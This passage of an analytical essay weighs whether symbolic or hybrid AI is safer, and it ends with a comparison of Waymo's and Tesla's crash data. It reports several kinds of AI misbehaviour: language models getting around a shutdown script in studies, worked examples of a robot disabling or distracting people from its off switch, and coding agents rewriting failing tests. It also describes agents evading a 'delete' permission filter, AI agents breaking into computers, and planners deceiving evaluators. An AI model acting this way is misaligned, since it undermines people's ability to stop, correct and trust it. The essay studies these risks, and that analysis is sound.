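Here d is the final distance in metres from the incorrect button. Someone standing on that button gets a score of about 0.08, and someone a metre or more away gets nearly 1. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line that determined whose score counted.

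| Score the robot maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when the human approached the wrong one |
| Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human approached the correct one |

The harmful robot used the same predictions as the helpful one. It identified which button the human was approaching and assumed that the human would follow its advice. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the knowledge a robot needs to behave ethically can always serve unethical purposes too.

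The experiment is tiny, and a realistic ethical layer would have many more parts than one score. Someone with a copy of a neural network's weights can also make this kind of change by retraining it. But retraining takes data and computing power and may have side effects, whereas adding a minus sign takes seconds and leaves the rest of the system intact. Easy editing helps anyone with access, including an honest owner who wants to correct a mistake.

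LeCun wants the main AI platforms to be open source and to share their guardrails. But a guardrail that the AI cannot change may still be easy for a person with the code to remove. In his slides, LeCun predicts that the "Good Guys' AI police" will defeat bad people who have powerful AI. That depends on the defenders having better AI, or enough of it, and has little to do with whether goals are explicit.

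Designers could try to lock the goal instead. LeCun's 2022 paper says the intrinsic cost must be closed to outside modification as well as to learning. A perfect lock would stop a thief from adding the minus sign, but it would also stop the owner from repairing a guardrail that turned out to be wrong. LeCun's trial-and-error approach requires such repairs. Designers could presumably fix the mistake only in new versions, so existing machines would keep it.

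Vanderelst and Winfield consider a less drastic lock, in which each robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They doubt this would deter determined designers or hackers, and call for laws that hold people responsible for what their robots do.

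## Would explicit planning make a system a more dangerous agent?

Explicit planning could make a system more dangerous. If a planner predicts accurately and scores plans only by whether its task gets done, plans that stop people from switching it off can score higher, because it can't finish the task once it is off. How much this matters depends on what the goal leaves out and on what the planner can affect. Leaving out the planner doesn't guarantee safety, because neural networks sometimes learn to plan without anyone designing them to.

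### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a warehouse robot scores 10 points for finishing a job and 0 if it doesn't finish. There is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch takes a little time, which costs 1 point. The robot's planner compares two plans:

leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 = 7

disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot disables the switch even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. Staying on is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal.

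Engineers could forbid the robot to touch the switch. But if it can distract the person at a cost of 2 points, that plan scores 8, which still beats 7. In general, avoiding shutdown pays whenever

cost of avoiding it < chance of being stopped × value of finishing

The right-hand side is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the engineers would have to forbid every trick that loses the robot less than 3 points, including those they haven't thought of. A robot that didn't know what the switch was for would leave it alone, but a more accurate world model makes the engineers' job harder because the planner can find more tricks that work.

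The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. His standard example is a chess robot, which can't play chess when unplugged. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot ends up killing a person who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro also doubted that prohibitions would work. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he suggested that an AI with an aversion to rewriting its own code might build another program to do the computing it could not do itself.

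He told the same audience that it made no difference whether engineers built a system from neural networks or theorem provers. His argument is therefore about goals and planning, and it applies no more to symbolic AI than to any other AI that has both.

Real chess programs have planned moves better than people for decades, and none has resisted being turned off. Their world models contain only chess positions, so they can't form plans to prevent a shutdown. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot would be dangerous because it also plans about its physical surroundings.

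Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become consistent maximisers even if they didn't start that way. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste energy travelling in circles, so it would have a reason to repair its preferences. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility, as the robot does, but is sceptical of arguments that capable agents must become maximisers.

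### Could a planner be willing to stop?

The robot's calculation assumes that being switched off is no evidence about whether it should continue. Suppose instead that the person stops the robot only when finishing the job would cause serious damage, and that this outcome is worth −20 under the robot's goal. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) − 1 = 0, while leaving it alone is still worth 7.

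Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters has a reason to comply. But the robot also has to trust the person's judgement. If it believes that 80% of shutdowns are mistakes, disabling the switch is worth 7.2, so the robot disables it. The argument also doesn't help if the designers left the damage out of the robot's goal.

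Another option is to give the robot points for being stopped. If it scores 10 whether it finishes or is stopped, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it 9. But if it scores 12 for being stopped, it does best by switching itself off or provoking someone to do it. With these numbers, any score between about 6.7 and 10 makes the robot leave the switch alone. That range shrinks if the robot loses fewer points by disabling the switch. If it loses only 0.1, the score has to be between about 9.7 and 10. The value of finishing may also change as the job goes on, and the score for being stopped would have to change with it.

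The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this problem in 2024. As Thorstad explains it, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it stays on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences depend only on the results, not on whether it has tampered with the button.

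Thorstad thinks this assumption is wrong for an agent that respects people's wishes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to obey. That seems right, but developers would have to build in that preference. For a planner with a hand-written goal, they would have to specify what counts as a request, who can make one and what counts as interfering with it.

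Thornley and his colleagues have tried a different solution, training agents to have no preference about how long they run. In small grid games, their agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect coins efficiently within each. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the ordinary agent is to resist shutdown and how much harm it could do.

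### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to work out mathematically how common these incentives are. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always acts optimally for those rewards. Once it enters the "off" state, it can never leave.

Suppose the agent can settle permanently in one of three states, "off", room A or room B, and wants the highest average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If there were 999 other states to settle in and all the rewards were different, "off" would be best in only one in every 1,000 arrangements. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any set of rewards, rearrange it among the states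 in every possible way and count how often each action is best.

They also define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

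In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the usual score.

These theorems cover only agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the idea to many less capable decision-makers. Their result requires a system to be "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting can redirect it from one outcome to others. For example, a program might choose A when a dial is set to 1 and B when it is set to any number from 2 to 6, so it chooses B for most settings. A program that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

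This complicates the case for explicit goals. A planner with a written goal that its owner can easily change is about as retargetable as a system can be, and the theorem applies to it for that reason.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The theorems count possible goals, but agents may be much more likely to have some goals than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of value systems that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person much more likely to commit a crime.

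He also imagines adding to the agent's world a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can't leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most reward functions will send the agent there. Engineers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

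Even if agents tend to avoid shutdown, they wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements of rewards more likely than others. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in the argument about instrumental goals but thought the case for catastrophe as the default outcome was vastly overstated.

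Thorstad's objection about likely goals is a good one, but it applies more to language models than to symbolic planners. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused on moral grounds. Its training on human writing had taught it a lot about what people would object to. But a traditional symbolic planner gets its goal from people who formalise it and code it in, and Thorstad concedes that goals specified this way could go dramatically wrong.

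A refusal in conversation is also weak evidence about behaviour. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Without a separate symbolic planner, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

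The researchers told these models to finish the problems but, at first, didn't tell them to allow themselves to be shut down. When they did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once they knew how to comply or why they were being shut down. This fits the robot's calculation fairly well, since the models carried on with a task when their instructions gave them no reason to stop. The results also suggest that ordinary instructions can often provide that reason. No lives depended on the outcome, so the tests provide little evidence about what a model would do if much more were at stake.

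Tarsney's view lies between Turner's and Thorstad's. He thinks power is useful for most goals, but that knowing this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. An agent choosing between a large sum of money and a well-equipped laboratory might prefer either, depending on what it wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because it could then achieve almost anything it wanted. The argument is therefore stronger for agents that researchers can't test safely than for the limited ones they can.

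### Agents that plan far ahead

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in the most capable ones. An agent that plans far enough ahead may behave well during a test because failing would stop it from achieving its goal later. They want governments to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to control the resources needed to build them.

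This proposal would apply to pure neural networks as well as hybrids, but many of the systems moving in this direction are hybrids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes language models connected to separate search programs. Some generate several answers and pick the best, while others use a general-purpose symbolic planner or the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo. The paper warns that this trend could eventually produce agents that plan over long periods far better than people.

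A longer planning horizon gives an agent more reason to avoid shutdown, because it would lose more future reward. If the warehouse robot scores only the next ten seconds of work, it loses almost no points by being shut down. If it expects 1,000 more jobs worth 10 points each, a 30% chance of being switched off permanently before the first one loses it 3,000 points on average. Avoiding that risk would then be worthwhile even if the robot had to sacrifice well over a thousand points to do it.

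### Bengio's scientist and LeCun's reply

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the proposal to prohibit these agents, wants to build AI that has no goals in the world. He and his colleagues describe such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate explicit hypotheses about how the world works, and another would use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If asked whether disabling the switch would help the robot finish its job, the system might give a probability of 98%, but it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

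Such a system could also block any action by another AI agent that it judged too likely to cause harm. It would have the explicit hypotheses that many advocates of symbolic AI want, but no explicit goals.

But a short program could turn such a predictor into an agent by listing 10,000 possible actions, using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carrying out the best one. The combination would be a planner with the same incentives as the robot. Keeping Scientist AI free of goals therefore also requires controlling what people connect it to.

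Bengio promoted the idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. LeCun responded with a post, reproduced on the blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, disagreeing with "the whole premise". He argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because "they don't have any objectives and merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. He wants systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails they must obey.

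Part of this dispute is about what counts as an objective. Training would reward Scientist AI for accurate probabilities, so in one sense it has an objective, but it lacks a preference about what happens in the world. A weather forecaster can aim to be accurate without wanting it to rain. LeCun is right that predictions are useful only if someone or something eventually uses them to choose an action, but a person could do that.

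LeCun's alternative is more vulnerable to the shutdown problem. A machine that can only pursue its given goals will leave its off switch alone only if a goal or guardrail gives it a reason to. If the guardrail just forbids touching the switch, the machine can still distract the person who would press it. LeCun could add a guardrail against distraction, but he would need a general definition of interference to cover tricks nobody has listed.

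### Is it safer to imitate people?

Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's design in 2023, agrees that language models get much of their behaviour from imitating people, and he thinks this makes them safer. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that training on human writing gives these models human habits directly, including decent ones. A model might stop work when told to because people in its training text usually do, without calculating whether stopping serves some goal.

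Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. It would learn a model of the world and choose actions for their predicted consequences, as he thinks the human brain does. Unlike a language model, it would not absorb human habits just by observing them. It might learn how people behave when they are kind and then use that knowledge to manipulate them. Whether it was kind would depend on its reward function, and designing a suitable one is the same unsolved problem he found in LeCun's design. He expects such a system to be ruthless by default.

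This argument is a serious problem for designs like LeCun's, which would replace imitation with planning so that the system is easier to control. If Byrnes is right, dropping imitation would remove a source of good behaviour before anyone had a substitute. The argument is less of a problem for a hybrid that keeps a language model and adds rules around it.

But the successor Byrnes describes doesn't exist, and his expectations depend partly on a theory of how the brain works. Imitation also has risks as well as benefits, because people lie, blackmail each other and resist being dismissed, and their writing describes all of this. Developers now train language models partly by rewarding successful results. The more they do this, the less the models' behaviour depends on imitation, and the less reassurance imitation provides.

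### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that planning and human habits can be combined safely in "language agents". In these agents, ordinary program code repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as readable text. They thought the rise of language agents should reduce estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned general AI to about a tenth of what they were.

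*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes how agents built on a language model work in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It adds what it sees to a file of memories, and the language model rates their importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

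According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, this design helps with three problems. Designers can state a goal in ordinary language instead of devising a numerical reward that might miss something important. The agent is less likely to learn the wrong goal from its training, because the goal is written down. And people can read its beliefs and plans. The argument doesn't require the agents to have real beliefs or desires, as long as they behave as if they did.

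The first of these advantages is an improvement on a hand-coded planner. A language model told to "finish the job" can probably infer that its user wouldn't want it to disable the off switch. But that inference happens inside the network, and the goal file contains only the words "finish the job". Two agents with identical goal files could treat the switch differently because they use different language models. People therefore have to understand the model as well as the goal file to predict what an agent will do.

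The Smallville agents also had no opportunity to do serious harm, so the party is evidence that written goals can guide complex behaviour, but not that the agents are safe. In a discussion of *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, one commenter asked about attacks on the underlying language model and whether the design would be too slow to compete. Kirk-Giannini later stressed that the paper's argument concerns people losing control of AI and does not cover deliberate misuse.

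### Planning that nobody programmed

A system built without a planner may still learn to plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that a neural network might learn to search for ways of achieving a goal because searching helped it do well in training. Nobody would have written the goal, and it might differ from what the designers wanted.

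They suggested that hard-coding a search procedure might reduce this risk, because the network inside a system gains less from learning its own planner if the system already has a good one. This is one of the few arguments that adding an explicit planner could make a system safer. It fits the idea that engineers can oversee a component more easily when they know where it is.

Networks have since learned to plan in simple settings. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck for good. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks with no built-in planner to play it. The networks solved more puzzles when given extra computing time before they moved, as one would expect if they were working out moves in advance.

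Bush and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Inside one of these networks, they found patterns that represented its planned routes for the boxes. When they changed the patterns to represent different routes, the network tended to follow those instead.

Language models can also plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model activated a representation of "rabbit", the word it would end the line with. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Nobody had programmed the model to choose its rhymes in advance, and its training had only rewarded it for predicting text and giving good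 responses.

These studies show that we can't infer from a system's design diagram that it doesn't plan, although planning a rhyme or a route for a box is very different from planning to escape human control. They also show that learned plans are harder to inspect. Researchers needed careful experiments to find one intended rhyme, whereas an explicit planner can print every plan it considers.

Hard-coded search doesn't necessarily prevent learned search, though. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines a neural network with an ordinary search over possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined the network on its own. From its internal activity, they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in a selected set of positions. The network had learned to look ahead even though the program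 around it already did so. Hubinger's suggestion could still be right, because the network might have learned to look ahead even more without the built-in search.

### Knowledge without goals, and goals without plans

Discussions of symbolic AI often treat explicit knowledge, explicit goals and planning as a package, but engineers can choose them separately.

| System | Explicit knowledge | Explicit goal | Planning |
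|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc answering a question | Yes | No | No; it searches for arguments, not actions |
| Simple thermostat | No | Yes, a temperature | No |
| Route planner | Yes, a map | Yes, a destination | Yes, but only over roads |
| Scientist AI, as proposed | Yes | No | No |
| Smallville agent | Yes, as text | Yes, as text | Yes, using a language model |
| Sokoban network | No | No | Yes, learned in training |

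A system has a reason to disable its off switch if it plans towards a goal, its world model includes the switch, and it can interfere with the switch. Explicit knowledge is not one of these conditions. For example, a hospital could use a symbolic database to check a language model's claims about drug interactions without giving any system a new goal or a new ability to act. A shield that only blocks actions also adds little danger of this kind, although it may need to look several steps ahead.

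Where a planner is necessary, engineers can restrict what it plans about, as they do with a route planner. The warehouse robot is harder to restrict. To avoid running into people, it has to predict where they will walk, and it may then predict that somebody is walking towards the switch.

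## What do systems already in use show?

Systems already in use don't show that hybrids are safer as a class, mostly because nobody has collected the data needed to tell. By Marcus's own standard, the leading coding agents are hybrids, and so are the agents that have broken into other people's computers. Waymo's self-driving cars use some explicit symbols and crash much less often than human drivers, but the published figures don't allow a fair comparison with Tesla's end-to-end system.

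### Claude Code's 486 branches

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, the programming agent that had impressed Marcus. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files. The leak exposed the product's harness, which is the ordinary code that surrounds the language model and runs its tools, memory and permissions, but not the model's weights.

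Marcus saw the code as a vindication. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line core with 486 branch points, where the program tests a condition to choose what to do next. He wrote that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it instantly, and that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He offered no test of that explanation. Nolan also reports that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness. Measuring how much would require running the same model in a simpler harness and comparing the results.

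In a footnote, Marcus admitted that the symbolic part is "a mess". Anyone can read a single branch, but some tests are nested up to 12 deep, and a reader has to keep all 12 in mind to know when the innermost line will run. If the 486 tests were independent yes-or-no questions, there would be 2⁴⁸⁶ combinations, a 147-digit number. Many of the tests probably exclude each other, so the real number should be far smaller. Even so, like XCON's rules, the code is easier to read than to change.

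Critics objected that Marcus was describing ordinary software. Every commercial language model runs inside a program, and if any such program makes the product neurosymbolic, then code that checks passwords would too. Some of the leaked rules are hardly more sophisticated than a password check. According to Scientific American, one appears to scan users' messages for phrases such as "this sucks" and record that the user was unhappy.

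Marcus has used the term consistently. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he defined neurosymbolic AI as combining neural networks with the symbolic methods used throughout logic, computer programming and classical AI. Claude Code fits that definition and d'Avila Garcez's, but probably not De Smet and De Raedt's, which requires a principled integration of learning and logic. Marcus's definition includes nearly every AI product, so it can't be used to distinguish safer products from more dangerous ones.

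The leak better supports the narrower claim that people can audit explicit code. Developers soon found instructions to remove Anthropic's internal names, and even the words "Claude Code", from the agent's work on public software projects, so that the work would look entirely human. Nobody could have found those instructions by reading the model's weights. But attackers could read the code too, and a security researcher told Nolan that it could help them get around the product's safeguards.

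### Every hacking agent is a hybrid

By September, Marcus wanted a pause on AI built around language models, and he wanted companies to stop giving it access to the internet. He contrasted this AI with deterministic software such as route planners, which had never hacked a website.

A language model by itself only produces text. It can hack a website only if an ordinary program runs the commands in that text. Marcus argued in the spring that any system that runs code relies on symbolic AI for a key part of the job. By that standard, every AI agent that has broken into a computer was a hybrid, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the agents that got into the systems of several US federal agencies.

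These break-ins make it hard to credit Claude Code's success to its hybrid design while blaming the failures of similar agents on their neural networks alone. They don't show that symbolic code makes AI dangerous. A model without tools couldn't have committed them, but it couldn't have done much useful work either. A harness gives an agent much of its power to do harm, because it supplies the tools. Engineers can also limit that power most easily in the harness, since internet access depends on ordinary settings that they can read and change.

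Marcus could reply that these agents are hybrids only in a minimal sense. After the leak, he wrote that only the first of the four steps in his 2020 programme, a hybrid architecture, had happened. A harness adds tools and filters around a language model, but it doesn't give the model an explicit account of how the world works or of what people value.

If a harness requires the user's permission to run any command containing the word "delete", an agent can write and run a short program that removes the files another way. The filter only compares text and has no information about which files the user would miss. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner would have done better because it checked the effects of each action, although somebody had to list those effects first.

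An explicit, deterministic check, such as a software test, can also fail as a safeguard if the agent can change it. Programmers complain that a coding agent told to fix a failing test sometimes rewrites the test and leaves the fault in the program.

This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that hybrids are safer with the much narrower claim that a system would be safer if explicit knowledge, sound reasoning and suitable values controlled what it did. No general-purpose agent like that is in use, so the record of today's agents can't confirm or refute the narrower claim.

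The reply also weakens Marcus's complaint about probabilistic cores. AlphaProof, which he praised in 2024, has a language model at its centre too. People can still rely on its proofs because Lean checks them. For the mathematics contest Marcus was writing about, people also translated the problems into formal language by hand. A coding agent has some exact checkers, such as software that detects syntax errors, but none can determine whether the agent was entitled to enter someone else's computer.

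### How explicit is a self-driving car?

Self-driving is the closest thing to a large field comparison. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a much smaller difference between the two systems than many people imagine when they think of Waymo's as a collection of hand-written rules and Tesla's as a single neural network.

Tesla once used explicit modules because they were easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI work, said the company found that "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer might have to decide, for example, how bad a pothole must be before a car should briefly cross into the next lane to avoid it. Tesla replaced the old code with a network that learns such judgements from examples.

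Waymo trains its network end to end too, which means that a mistake in the final driving decision leads to adjustments in every part. But "end to end" in this sense describes how engineers train a network, not how they divide it up. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes three parts:

1. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to locate objects quickly.
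2. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. It might suggest turning around because a vehicle is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear.
3. The last part predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

The parts communicate largely through learned numbers that no programmer chose, but the network also produces readable symbols, including a list of objects and a layout of the road. Engineers can compare the list with what was really there. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

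Waymo now rejects both a collection of specialised modules and a pure end-to-end system. It says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its early modules became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, and that a pure end-to-end system risks failures that nobody can explain. Waymo's system includes a validation layer that checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

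That makes the layer a kind of shield, but Waymo calls it AI-based, so it isn't purely symbolic. It also relies partly on signals from the network that proposed the path, so if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the layer may approve a path that would hit them. Waymo doesn't report in either post how often the layer overrides the network, which would be the most direct evidence of how much the layer contributes to safety.

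Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, has proposed a more explicit check. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua give a formula for the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a for its whole reaction time ρ and then brakes at only a moderate rate b. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

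Engineers can prove that a car keeping this distance won't hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. Anyone can also see what the rule requires and dispute its numbers. But as with a shield, the guarantee is lost if the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead or the road is icy.

The companies disagree about which design makes safety easier to achieve. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale the company operates. Tesla and Wayve, a British start-up, expect large, simple networks to win in the end because they improve with more data. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, which has years of test data that its rivals lack. The rivals also have reasons to exaggerate. Wayve presents its design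 as a single network, but its diagram includes a separate "safety expert" component.

### Waymo against human drivers

The best independent evidence about Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park, while people report only about half of their crashes. The IIHS researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they kept any crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

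Only 22% of the 736 crashes examined met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo also publishes its own comparison of crashes that injured someone, and by June 2026 it covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The table shows how Waymo's crash rate differed from the human rate in each comparison.

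| City | IIHS: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| All cities studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The large differences for San Francisco and Austin show how much a result can depend on the period and on what counts as a crash. IIHS had few Austin crashes, so its figure there is unreliable. The overall advantage is more robust. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

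The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two other limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the period, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty seats can't explain why Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians, though. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians and estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. An earlier Waymo study, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found a similar 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles.

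This is strong evidence that a partly explicit system can drive safely where Waymo operates, but it doesn't show that the explicit parts make it safe. Waymo gradually replaced its specialised modules with larger networks, so the record covers several designs, and nobody outside the company can tell how the current design would perform without its validation layer.

### Tesla's missing figures

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not disclose their driverless mileage. Tesla has since released some figures, but outsiders have had to piece them together. DSHR's Blog (2026), which calls the numbers appalling, cites an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles.

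That rate may be much less alarming than it looks. IIHS's figures imply that human drivers have about 4 crashes per million miles that are serious enough to report to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes met that standard, as in the IIHS study, its rate would be about 3.9 per million, close to the human rate. But regulators raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in 2025, so the right share for Tesla could be higher. If half did, Tesla's rate would be about 8.8, more than twice the human rate. Outsiders couldn't tell which estimate was closer, because Tesla had redacted its descriptions of the crashes.

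For most of those miles, the cars also carried a safety monitor, a person on board to prevent accidents. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counts nine of the crashes between July and November 2025, when every car had a monitor. The monitors may have prevented other crashes.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made in July. At 4 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 1.5 crashes over that distance and a 22% chance of having none. Even if "notable" meant the same as IIHS's standard, 380,000 miles would be too few to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

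More recent reports are no easier to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newest robotaxi. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of them happened in driverless service, and those four were all at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard. The US road safety regulator NHTSA is also considering a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), it had received reports of four incidents but no crashes.

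Tesla also sells a version of its software to ordinary drivers, who have to supervise it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the deaths from redacted federal records. Tesla's software was reportedly on, but the records don't show that it caused the crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from the critical newsletter Motorhead, argues that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven. It also reports that the share of driving away from highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City streets are harder to drive on, so the crash rate could rise even if the software got no worse.

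### Five differences besides the design

Even with complete figures from both companies, a lower crash rate for Waymo would not show that explicit structure caused it, because the cars differ in too many other ways.

| What differs | How it affects the comparison |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo adds lidar and radar, and radar can detect objects through heavy rain or fog. |
| Maps | Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, which help when visibility is poor. |
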